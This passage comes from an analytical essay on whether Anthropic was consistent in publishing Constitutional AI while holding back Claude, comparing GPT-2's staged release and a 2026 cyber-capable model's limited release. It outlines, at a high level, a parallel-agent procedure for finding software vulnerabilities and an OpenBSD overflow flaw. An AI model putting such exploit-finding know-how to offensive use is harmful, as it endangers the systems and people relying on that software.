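This does not prove that Gemma and Qwen were unsuitable from the start, because disabling refusals had damaged them more. Qwen's score on a test of moral judgement fell by 20 points, to little better than chance. Both models still recognised harm fairly well in multiple-choice questions, the format Anthropic's feedback model uses to compare answers. They might therefore have done better at the reinforcement learning stage than at the critiques, but Chacón Menke and Phan did not train any models to test this.

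### What AI labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that in 2023 it cost about $0.06 to have an AI label a pair of summaries and about $0.67 to have a human do it. The gap has since widened. Nathan Lambert, who also worked on Zephyr, wrote in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that by 2026 a preference label from a human cost at least about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while one from a leading model cost less than $0.01.

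These prices give a rough idea of what a rival could save. Anthropic's feedback model made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. At the 2023 prices, labeling them would have cost about $122,000 with humans and about $11,000 with AI. At Lambert's prices, it would cost between about $180,000 and $1.8 million with humans and less than $2,000 with AI. These sums matter a great deal to a university group but not to a company training a leading model. DeepSeek used 2.788 million processor-hours to train V3, which even at a dollar an hour would have cost more than 20 times as much as the human labels at the 2023 price.

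A large laboratory probably benefited more from the time saved. But AI labels have not made human labels unnecessary. Lambert advised beginners to try AI feedback first but expected larger projects to add human feedback eventually, because researchers had not established where each works better. Lee and colleagues combined the two and did no better than with human feedback alone.

### What was already public in 2022

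Other researchers had developed much of Constitutional AI before Anthropic published it. In Anthropic's paper, Bai and colleagues described the methods in three earlier papers as "very similar to our supervised constitutional step". One of those papers came from OpenAI, where William Saunders and colleagues had trained models to criticise answers so that people could judge them more easily.

Other papers contained different parts of the method. In September 2022, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot. Its developers divided good behaviour into separate written rules and asked people to judge whether Sparrow broke them. In October, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues reported that a language model could improve by training on its own answers. In another 2022 paper, Minae Kwon and colleagues used a language model to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues later listed that paper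 among the work that inspired them.

Bai and colleagues thanked Maja Trebacz, a co-author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper, for commenting on a draft of their Constitutional AI paper, so at least one person who had worked on Sparrow knew about the method before it was public. That does not mean DeepMind used the information, but it suggests that Anthropic did not closely guard the method.

No earlier paper had combined all these parts, replaced the human harmlessness labels and tested the result on a 52-billion-parameter model. Lambert considers Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-generated data for RLHF. A competitor that already had the parts still learned from Anthropic that the combination worked, which could save it from spending months on an idea that might fail.

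### Citation and dependence

Later papers often cite Anthropic for the general idea of AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares only its main title with Lambert's book, calls Constitutional AI "one influential example". *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) cites Anthropic's paper for rewards based on AI feedback but credits other researchers with the rubric methods. Such citations show that researchers know where an idea appeared, but they might have been able to do the same work without Anthropic's paper.

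| Project | What it took from Anthropic's 2022 papers | What it had from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's constitutional model | Principles, red-team prompts and both stages | Mistral's model, DPO |
| Zhang | Principles, red-team prompts and both stages | Llama 3, GPT-4o as judge, DPO |
| Gemini | A loose version of revising and choosing answers | Google's models, content policies and human labels |
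| Lee and colleagues | The idea of RLAIF and the human comparisons for conversation | PaLM 2 and other work on rewards from language models |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The general approach and its name | Its own model as judge, voting |
| Zephyr | At most the general idea of AI feedback | GPT-4's scores, Mistral's model, DPO |

The first two projects, which were small and mainly about harmlessness, relied most on Anthropic's materials. Zephyr, which was about helpfulness, relied on them least. This supports Anthropic's decision to publish, because the people who most needed its materials used them for safety. DeepSeek is the main exception, since it named the method and used it for general performance, but by December 2024 it could have learned to train with an AI judge from many other papers.

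*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that several current models use approaches similar to Constitutional AI, and gives the example of Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers used principles based on Swiss constitutional values. Companies that keep their training methods private may also have used Constitutional AI or a similar approach, so the published cases probably understate how widely both are used.

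### How soon others would have had it

OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released Claude. OpenAI had used GPT-4 itself to check answers against written rubrics, and the results supplied part of the reward in safety training. It did not say when it began this work, so it may have learned something from Anthropic's paper, published three months earlier. But OpenAI had published its own research on self-critique and had a stronger model to use as a judge, so it could quite plausibly have reached the idea independently.

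Without Anthropic's paper, OpenAI would probably have had something equivalent by the spring of 2023, and Google by the end of that year. The estimate for Google is less certain because Lee and colleagues built on Anthropic's work as well as on other papers. Publication therefore brought the method to these two companies zero to twelve months sooner, most likely a few months.

Smaller developers could do little with the full method in December 2022, because they lacked good open models and an easy way to train on preferences. Llama, GPT-4, DPO and Mistral's model all arrived during the next ten months. By then, AI feedback was also spreading through Self-Instruct, which a separate group had introduced later in December 2022. In Self-Instruct, a language model writes instructions and answers for its own training. Tunstall and colleagues traced the practice of training small models on the output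 of larger ones to that work. Small developers would probably have been using AI feedback for helpfulness by late 2023 even if Anthropic had not published, but using it for harmlessness would have taken more work without Anthropic's principles and prompts.

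## Two comparable cases: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI in February 2019 and helped it publish a paper on its language model GPT-2 while withholding the full version for nearly nine months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it. In both cases the company mainly feared misuse, whereas Amodei has said that he held back the first Claude largely to avoid a race. That difference probably explains why the companies announced GPT-2 and Mythos Preview themselves, while the public heard about the first Claude only through rumours.

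### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could often continue in fluent prose for a page or more. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model.

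OpenAI did not expect withholding the full GPT-2 model to stop anyone determined to reproduce it, and wrote that some researchers already could. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people time to discuss what such models might do. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Larger versions followed in stages. Synced (2019) reported the last of them on 5 November.

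| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | The technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample text from all four sizes and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | The accompanying code |

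Three of the seven people who wrote the February announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. Dario Amodei also co-wrote the technical paper, and Amanda Askell worked on the May update. The announcement quotes OpenAI's charter from the year before, in which OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. In 2023 Anthropic stated a similar rule, that it generally keeps capabilities research private. The founders may well have brought the idea with them from OpenAI, though the resemblance alone does not prove it.

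### How other groups rebuilt GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had released a full-size model, and some other researchers had also chosen to release their models in stages. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the one OpenAI was withholding.

Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt the full-sized model and put its weights online. They had never worked on language models before, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2*. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, following OpenAI's description. The GPT-2 paper said little about how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and the students could not reach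 its authors, so they devised their own rules. Their model still performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices.

Gokaslan and colleagues thought that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to copy, and that two inexperienced students had shown it was not. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help defenders. The first argument is strong, but OpenAI had claimed only to be buying time. The students needed OpenAI's paper, another group's code and Google's computers, and the first public copy of the full-sized model took at least six months to appear.

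When OpenAI released its own full model in November, it gave evidence on both sides. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions:

- 355 million parameters: 6.07 out of 10
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The last step added so little that OpenAI felt more comfortable taking it. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector missed about one in twenty texts from the full model. OpenAI acknowledged that people could copy such models whether or not it released them.

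Comparing each version only with the one before it can make every release look harmless. The full GPT-2 model scored only 0.19 points higher than the August version, which OpenAI itself had released, but 0.84 points higher than the May version. Anthropic's reason for releasing Claude in 2023, that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed, has a similar weakness. The main difference is that other companies, rather than Anthropic itself, had narrowed the gap.

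OpenAI considered the trial a success and, according to MIT Technology Review, concluded in its report that both staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the approach caused debate but still had supporters four years later.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Build Fast with AI, a company blog and not a strong source, internal documents had leaked twelve days earlier, on 26 March, and Anthropic had then confirmed that the model existed.

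The danger this time was computer crime. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers. Attackers could use such a model to break into computers, while defenders could use it to find and repair the flaws first. Anthropic therefore offered the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

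Google was one of the named partners, although it is one of Anthropic's main competitors in AI. Anthropic's willingness to give a rival access to its newest model suggests that a race was not its chief fear. The terms restricted partners to security work, however, and they used the model through Anthropic's service or cloud platforms without receiving the weights.

Anthropic wrote in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its formal safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. Anthropic had no published rule for withholding Claude in 2022 and had one by 2026, but that policy did not require this decision, so both decisions were a matter of judgement.

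### What Anthropic disclosed about its search for flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic also described the simple procedure it had used to find the flaws. It put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each with a short instruction to find a vulnerability in a different file. Each copy could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Another copy checked the reports and discarded trivial ones.

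One search of this kind found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD checked where a range of received data ended but not where it began. An attacker could choose a starting number extreme enough to overflow the computer's arithmetic, which made the system treat the number as both too low and too high. The system then wrote to an invalid address and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

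After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) later named the ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

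Carlini and colleagues published details only of flaws that developers had already fixed. For some of the others, they published a cryptographic hash of a report, which is a short string computed from its text. Nobody can recover the report from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. This let Anthropic show, without helping attackers, that it had written the report by a certain date. Anthropic could not use the hash to show that the report was correct, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify.

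Independent testing partly supported Anthropic's claims. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview surpassed earlier models but could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, as Help Net Security reported in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Willison also thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. These outside judgements are worth more than Anthropic's own description, because Anthropic benefits when people believe it has built an extraordinary model.

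The search procedure was easy to copy with another model, but the results depended on how capable that model was. Constitutional AI likewise worked poorly with weaker judges. Rivals could not copy Mythos Preview's training from the post, but they did learn from Carlini and colleagues that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to attack software. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Any laboratory making similar improvements could therefore expect the same ability to emerge, and The Decoder wrote that comparable models were probably not far behind.

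### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted people to be able to use models of that class once it had better safeguards. It released one, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later, on 9 June. *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system sends Fable 5 users' questions on certain subjects, including computer security and biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Approved organisations received the same model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

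Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the change came, since Anthropic had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The delay gave defenders some useful time. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. But flaws take longer to repair than to find. As of April, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of those Anthropic had found.

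Fable 5 also had limits that Anthropic had not made clear to users. The company withdrew them after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* the day after the release. People who could not use GPT-2 or Mythos Preview at least knew what the developer was withholding. A hidden limit is worse for researchers in this respect because they may mistake it for a weakness of the model.

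On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check everyone's nationality in time, so it suspended both models for all users (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

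Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the weights, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after November 2019. Sending risky questions to a weaker model also works only while the company runs the service, since people with the weights could remove the safeguard. A company that starts with a hosted service can still lose control of its model, as Stability AI did in 2022 when the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after it first offered access. Anthropic's approach to releasing its strongest models in 2026 is therefore incompatible with publishing their weights, whatever the benefits of open models for researchers.

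On 6 October 2026 Anthropic changed the restriction into a permit system with three levels of access, through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks. The public can use models of this class, but with some capabilities blocked.

### The 2026 constitution and what Anthropic says about training

Anthropic said far more about what Mythos Preview could do than about how the model was trained. The system card covers training in a few paragraphs. The data included public web pages, private collections and text written by other models. Anthropic then trained the model further to behave according to the values in Claude's constitution. It also hires people to choose between answers, so AI feedback has not replaced human preferences entirely. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods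 of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Disclosing so little about training fits Anthropic's 2023 rule on capabilities research.

Anthropic has been much more open about its aims. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude under Creative Commons' CC0 terms, which let anyone reuse the text for any purpose without permission. The document mostly explains, largely to Claude itself, how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, whereas the 2023 version was a list. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude uses the constitution to produce training conversations and rank possible answers, so Anthropic still uses the central idea of the 2022 paper.

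A competitor may copy the new constitution in full but would still have to work out how to train a model with it, unlike a reader of the 2022 paper. The constitution is more useful to people who want to judge whether Claude behaves as intended. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a direct test of how closely the model follows the constitution.

### The three cases compared

| | GPT-2 | First Claude | Claude Mythos Preview |
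|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Misuse, such as fake news and spam | A race, along with other harmful consequences | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| Whether the public knew of the model | Yes, from the start | Only through rumours | Yes, from the announcement or the reported leak |
| What the company published meanwhile | A paper on the model and smaller versions of it | A training method tested on other models | Test results, a search procedure and details of repaired flaws |
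| What others could do with it | Rebuild the model | Train their own models with AI feedback | Repeat the search with their own models |
| Time until a wider release | Nearly nine months | Six months to a year | Nine weeks, for a version with safeguards |
| What preceded that release | Replications and little sign of misuse | ChatGPT | New safeguards |

Announcing a model can help people prepare for its misuse, but it may also start a race, so a company that fears a race has more reason to keep quiet than one that fears misuse. Anthropic's silence about Claude in December 2022 is consistent with fear of a race. By April 2026 the race was already well under way, so announcing Mythos Preview could encourage rivals but could not start it. Anthropic's attitude to competition had also changed, at least between countries. In *Project Glasswing* it wrote that the United States and its allies "must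 maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

GPT-2 shows how publishing can undermine a restriction. OpenAI's paper described the model OpenAI was withholding, and in 2019 a determined group could afford to build one like it. The Constitutional AI paper undermined the restriction on Claude much less, because it did not explain how to build a model as capable as Claude.

Anthropic also seems to have given up less by holding back Mythos Preview in 2026 than by holding back Claude in 2022, when it may have lost the consumer market. In 2026 it attracted enormous attention and planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. The later decision is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic will put safety before money, although the free credits and the $4 million it gave to open-source security groups were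 real expenses.

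## Arguments for and against the combination

The best argument that Anthropic was consistent is that competitors learn different things from a public chatbot than from a paper on training. A chatbot that anyone can try shows executives and investors what is possible and what people will pay for. A paper on making assistants harmless helps engineers improve a model they already have, but does little for anyone without one. A company that fears a race should therefore hold back the chatbot but can still publish the paper, especially if competitors who follow it will train safer assistants.

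### What a rival learns from a chatbot and from a paper

Events at Google support the claim about chatbots. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, GPT-3 shocked some of Google's researchers in 2020, when OpenAI opened the model to programmers. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders adopted the idea only after ChatGPT threatened the company's business more than two years later. Hao tells similar stories about Meta and several Chinese companies. In her account, GPT-3 interested researchers, but the people who controlled budgets acted only after a chatbot became popular with the public.

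One commenter on Anthropic's March 2023 statement, however, thought that knowing something is possible is usually most of what a competitor needs to reproduce it, though some results depend on a clever trick that outsiders would still have to find. If so, a paper can reveal as much as a demonstration. A capable rival that knew AI feedback worked could have figured out much of the rest. But a paper reaches a different audience than a demonstration does. An engineer who reads about AI feedback may train the next assistant differently, but is unlikely to persuade a chief executive to spend billions more on AI.

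The method offered little to developers without a strong model. In a footnote to its statement, Anthropic guessed that the leading models of 2023 had taken about 50 times as much computing power to train as the original GPT-3. A paper on harmlessness could not make up for a lack of computing power. Publication probably brought in few new competitors, but it could still have helped existing ones.

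How much publishing Constitutional AI helped other companies depends partly on whether they had capable chatbots that they were holding back because of bad behaviour. In an online argument about RLHF in early 2023, one commenter guessed that the technique did little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch largely based on the bad ones. Another pointed to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that was notorious for hostile replies. This commenter believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF and judged the result commercially unviable. The example is weak evidence by itself, because others blamed poor training data or noted that Sydney could search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it.

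Even so, the guess about bad answers is plausible, and it weakens the case for consistency. A cautious competitor's product may have needed harmlessness training most. But in December 2022, the competitor could already get most of that benefit from RLHF. Constitutional AI was cheaper and produced fewer evasive refusals, which was useful but unlikely to decide whether a company could launch a chatbot.

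The argument that the two choices were consistent also assumes that holding Claude back kept the demonstration from competitors. It only partly did, since rumours of the model probably hastened ChatGPT's release. This made holding Claude back less effective, but not inconsistent with publishing Constitutional AI.

### What Anthropic could not take back

If Anthropic had opened Claude to the public in 2022 and seen signs of harm, it could have closed the website, but it had no way to withdraw the Constitutional AI method once engineers had read the paper. Someone unsure about the effects of two actions should normally take more care over the permanent one, and Anthropic appears to have done the opposite.

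The method was also very general, because cheap feedback helps every developer that trains an assistant for any purpose. Anthropic would have difficulty claiming that it overlooked this, since it later cited Constitutional AI as an early example of AI speeding up AI research.

One reply to the objection about permanence is that shutting down a chatbot does not undo the effects of releasing it. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. If OpenAI had then shut it down, Google's executives would still have known that people wanted such a product. For a developer worried about a race, release is therefore about as permanent as publication. The ability to withdraw a model matters much more for misuse, because a criminal who loses access to a chatbot also loses its help. If Amodei's later account is right and Anthropic mainly feared a race, the objection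 is much weaker.

The point about cheap feedback is harder to answer, since Anthropic could not restrict a public paper to careful developers. Its best reply is that careless developers need the method too. Anthropic believed that using AI to extend human supervision, the first aim in the December paper, was the only way to oversee advanced systems adequately. If that is right, every developer of very capable models will eventually need something like Constitutional AI, and those without it may go ahead with worse supervision. That would make the method's generality a reason to share it. This reply depends on AI feedback working for systems far more capable than those of 2022, and Anthropic conceded that such techniques needed much more work before they would be reliable at human level.

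Anthropic could also have waited until March and published the paper alongside Claude, when it would have known more about how competitors were reacting to ChatGPT. But any good from the paper would have come three months later, so waiting would have been worthwhile only if Anthropic might have learned something that changed its mind.

### The dispute over RLHF

AI safety researchers were already having much the same argument about RLHF. Christiano published his defence of that research in January 2023, between the Constitutional AI paper and the release of Claude. He wanted a basic version to build on, and he argued that few people would take warnings about RLHF's limits seriously until someone had built it and observed the failures. He added that more ambitious methods, such as debate, would need many of the same components. He expected safety research to contribute only a small part of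 capabilities progress, because relatively few people do it and they are not trying to speed that progress up. He also thought it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that nobody would use RLHF because nobody had thought of it.

In a separate online exchange, he put rough numbers on the effect. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their influence on capabilities, he expected them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He suggested judging research by something like

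value = safety progress − X · acceleration

where X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. Suppose one project produces ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration, while another produces one unit of safety progress and no acceleration. The first is better as long as X is less than 9, but a strict rule against helping capabilities would favour the second.

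Christiano also thought people should object when a laboratory stirs up hype for its own advantage, but not when safety research makes products more viable. He believed ChatGPT had caused so much excitement because of how OpenAI released it. He considered Anthropic a reasonable model of good behaviour because it had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. Although he was not discussing Constitutional AI, his position amounts to a defence of both publishing the method and holding back Claude. He was not a neutral judge, since he had done some of the research he was defending, had worked under Dario Amodei and later became a trustee of Anthropic.

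One of his arguments is harder to reconcile with holding Claude back. He warned that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He similarly attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what people believed about language models and what the models could do. Keeping an impressive chatbot private leaves that gap open, so if sudden surprises are dangerous, Anthropic's restraint also had a downside.

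One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which would bring powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano put the effect of the release at 1 to 4 weeks, compared with a few days for his own research. These figures are guesses, but the disagreement behind them matters for Anthropic's policy. Christiano could treat research and release separately because he credited the release for ChatGPT's success, while the critic credited RLHF. If the critic was right, a laboratory that publishes its training methods and withholds its chatbot may be publishing the more important of the two.

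Even then, the argument applies more strongly to Anthropic's April paper on RLHF than to Constitutional AI, because competitors already had RLHF by December.

### A stricter rule for safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure capability externalities, and suggested that the more cautious ones try to avoid them altogether. In the exchange with Christiano, a participant who took the same position argued that researchers should follow a rule instead of weighing each case, because they have strong incentives to make models more capable, work under competitive pressure and are prone to motivated reasoning. A rule with measurable results would give them less room to deceive themselves. Anthropic relies on the kind of judgement this participant distrusted when it weighs the benefits and risks of each release.

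Constitutional AI does not obviously break the stricter rule, since the December experiments show little sign of a general gain in ability. The participant also distinguished capability from commercial value. People are more likely to deploy a system they consider safe, but the participant thought this sped up AI very little compared with research aimed directly at capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a reason to publish. They encourage researchers to reduce the cost of safety features so that future developers will include more of them, and Constitutional AI made harmlessness training cheaper.

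The wider use of AI feedback is more troubling. The participant counted helpfulness, reasoning and recursive self-improvement as general capabilities. If a safety technique became the best way to improve ordinary performance, they expected many capabilities researchers to start working on it, and thought safety researchers should then work on something else. AI feedback moved toward this, as DeepSeek's use of it and the later work on rubrics show. A researcher applying the rule in December 2022 might have approved the paper because of its experiments, but would have had more doubts after seeing what others did with the method. Since Anthropic could not withdraw the paper, it needed to forecast those uses before publishing. At least one was easy to foresee, because Bai and colleagues expected AI feedback to replace human labels for helpfulness.

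### If others would soon have found the method

Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that somebody would have developed it anyway. The same was probably true of AI feedback. He recalled that people had already discussed replacing new human labels with a model's own predictions of human judgements in the early days of RLHF. By 2022 several groups had published parts of the method.

His critic thought this kind of defence was inconsistent. People who worked on RLHF had argued that their work was valuable because it might not have happened without them, so they could not also dismiss its harm by saying that someone else would have caused it.

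A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose others would have found Constitutional AI m months after Anthropic published it. Publication then brings forward both the safety benefit and the cost of acceleration by m months. If s is the benefit per month and a is the cost per month, measured on the same scale,

net effect = m · (s − a)

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

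| Months until others find the method | Net effect if s = 10 and a = 4 | Net effect if s = 4 and a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 − 48 = +72 | 48 − 120 = −72 |
| 3 | 30 − 12 = +18 | 12 − 30 = −18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A shorter delay makes publication matter less, but it does not make a harmful publication beneficial. Someone who defends the paper by saying that rivals were only a few months behind still has to argue that s is greater than a.

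The calculation becomes more favourable to Anthropic if the benefit and the cost have different delays. A large competitor that discovers the method privately can use it in its products straight away. Small developers, academics and the public have to wait until somebody publishes it. Without Anthropic's paper, the acceleration might therefore have arrived well before most of the safety benefit. With separate delays,

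net effect = m_s · s − m_a · a

With the unfavourable values from the table, s = 4 and a = 10, a month of acceleration does more harm than a month of safety benefit does good. Publication still does more good than harm overall if large competitors would have found the method in 3 months but nobody would have published a usable version for 12, since the net effect is 12 · 4 − 3 · 10 = +18.

Later events give this version some support. Small projects concerned with harmlessness relied most on Anthropic's materials, while the large laboratories were probably close to the method already. But OpenAI publicly described a related technique in March 2023, so the difference between the two delays may have been much smaller than in the example.

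The same reasoning applies to Claude. OpenAI was probably only months from releasing its own chatbot when Anthropic finished the model, so an early release would also have changed the timing by only a few months. Anthropic thought those months mattered, so it cannot dismiss the months of help it gave competitors by arguing that they would soon have found the method themselves. To be consistent, it has to believe that having chatbots a month earlier is harmful on balance but having Constitutional AI a month earlier is beneficial. That is a reasonable position, at least for the method as Anthropic tested it. The March 2023 statement contains arguments for this position but no estimate of either effect.

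### Publishing as good business

Anthropic may also have published the method because doing so gave competitors little and benefited the company. The competitors best able to use Constitutional AI were already close to having it, and the model, which was much harder to copy, remained Anthropic's main asset. The paper strengthened the company's reputation as a safety laboratory and gave researchers another reason to work there. Prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommended it as an employer.

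Matuschak had noticed that the March statement did not mention incentives. He thought a company claiming to resist the pressure to speed up should give its readers an extended justification. His demand is fair, and explaining Anthropic's choices only in terms of safety leaves something out.

The commercial explanation accounts well for Anthropic's publishing the paper and refusing to release Claude's weights, but it explains less well why, in the months before ChatGPT, the company kept even paying customers from using a chatbot that might have made it famous. Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, later wrote that the founders could easily have raised their initial money from ordinary venture capitalists. He believed they had not wanted the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. As an investor and a funder of AI safety work, he has reason to think well of them,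 but his account fits Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022.

Internal records would support the commercial explanation if they showed managers discussing recruitment or publicity when they approved the paper. So would evidence that Anthropic regularly published safety techniques it could share without losing business and kept equally useful ones that gave it an advantage. The explanation would lose support if Anthropic had published a safety technique that seriously hurt its business, or had withheld prestigious but commercially worthless research because it seemed dangerous. Outsiders can look for publications that hurt the business, but Anthropic's confidential infohazard reviews would hide most research withheld for safety.

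The commercial and safety motives are also compatible. A laboratory that wants to influence how others train AI needs good researchers and a good reputation, so evidence that managers cared about recruitment would not rule out a safety motive.

### Fifteen days after ChatGPT

The timing of Constitutional AI suggests another possibility, that Anthropic may have published it because circumstances had changed, without any settled policy of sharing methods and withholding models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT 15 days earlier, on 30 November. Before then, an impressive paper about a helpful and harmless assistant might have drawn attention to what such systems could do. Afterwards, anyone could try one for free, so the paper could add little to the excitement.

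Anthropic did not do the research in 15 days, so ChatGPT could have affected only the final decision to publish or the choice of date. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that Anthropic published its RLHF method and some of the data in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT and at about the time it was training the first Claude. The company was therefore already publishing methods and withholding its best model before ChatGPT could have influenced it.

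Messages from early December 2022 could still show that ChatGPT mattered, if someone at Anthropic cited it as a reason to go ahead with the paper. A schedule showing that the company had postponed publication until after the launch would also be evidence of this. If Anthropic had approved the paper and set a date before 30 November, the 15-day interval would be a coincidence.

### The charge of moderate accelerationism

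Some critics think the bigger mistake was building Claude at all. In an online essay, one of them accused Anthropic's founders of having acted as "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI, meaning that they repeatedly chose actions that sped up AI and justified them with flawed arguments about safety.

Much of the critic's evidence concerns GPT-3. According to Hao, Dario Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand processors of a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, published the paper on scaling laws with colleagues, and they later helped publish the paper on GPT-3. The critic asked why people who wanted to keep competitors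 from improving their models would tell them how to do it.

Amodei's reported plan for GPT-3 resembles what Anthropic later did with Claude. In both cases he wanted to build a powerful model early and take time over its release. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika criticised a similar argument that a well-intentioned laboratory must race ahead of everyone else. They doubted that any laboratory could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they thought it might reduce the danger more by putting the extra resources into safety research.

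The charge is more persuasive against OpenAI in 2020 than against the Constitutional AI paper. Competitors could learn from the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers how to make models more powerful in general, whereas the Constitutional AI paper was mainly about making an existing model harmless. Anthropic's later rule of generally keeping capabilities research private would probably have covered both 2020 papers. The founders may have decided that publishing them was a mistake, or they may have had more to lose once they were running their own company.

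The critic acknowledged that his essay was not a balanced analysis, and he relied heavily on Hao's book. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of his factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not have time for a detailed rebuttal. The critic also guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That estimate covers everything OpenAI did, so it does not measure how much Anthropic's two choices mattered.

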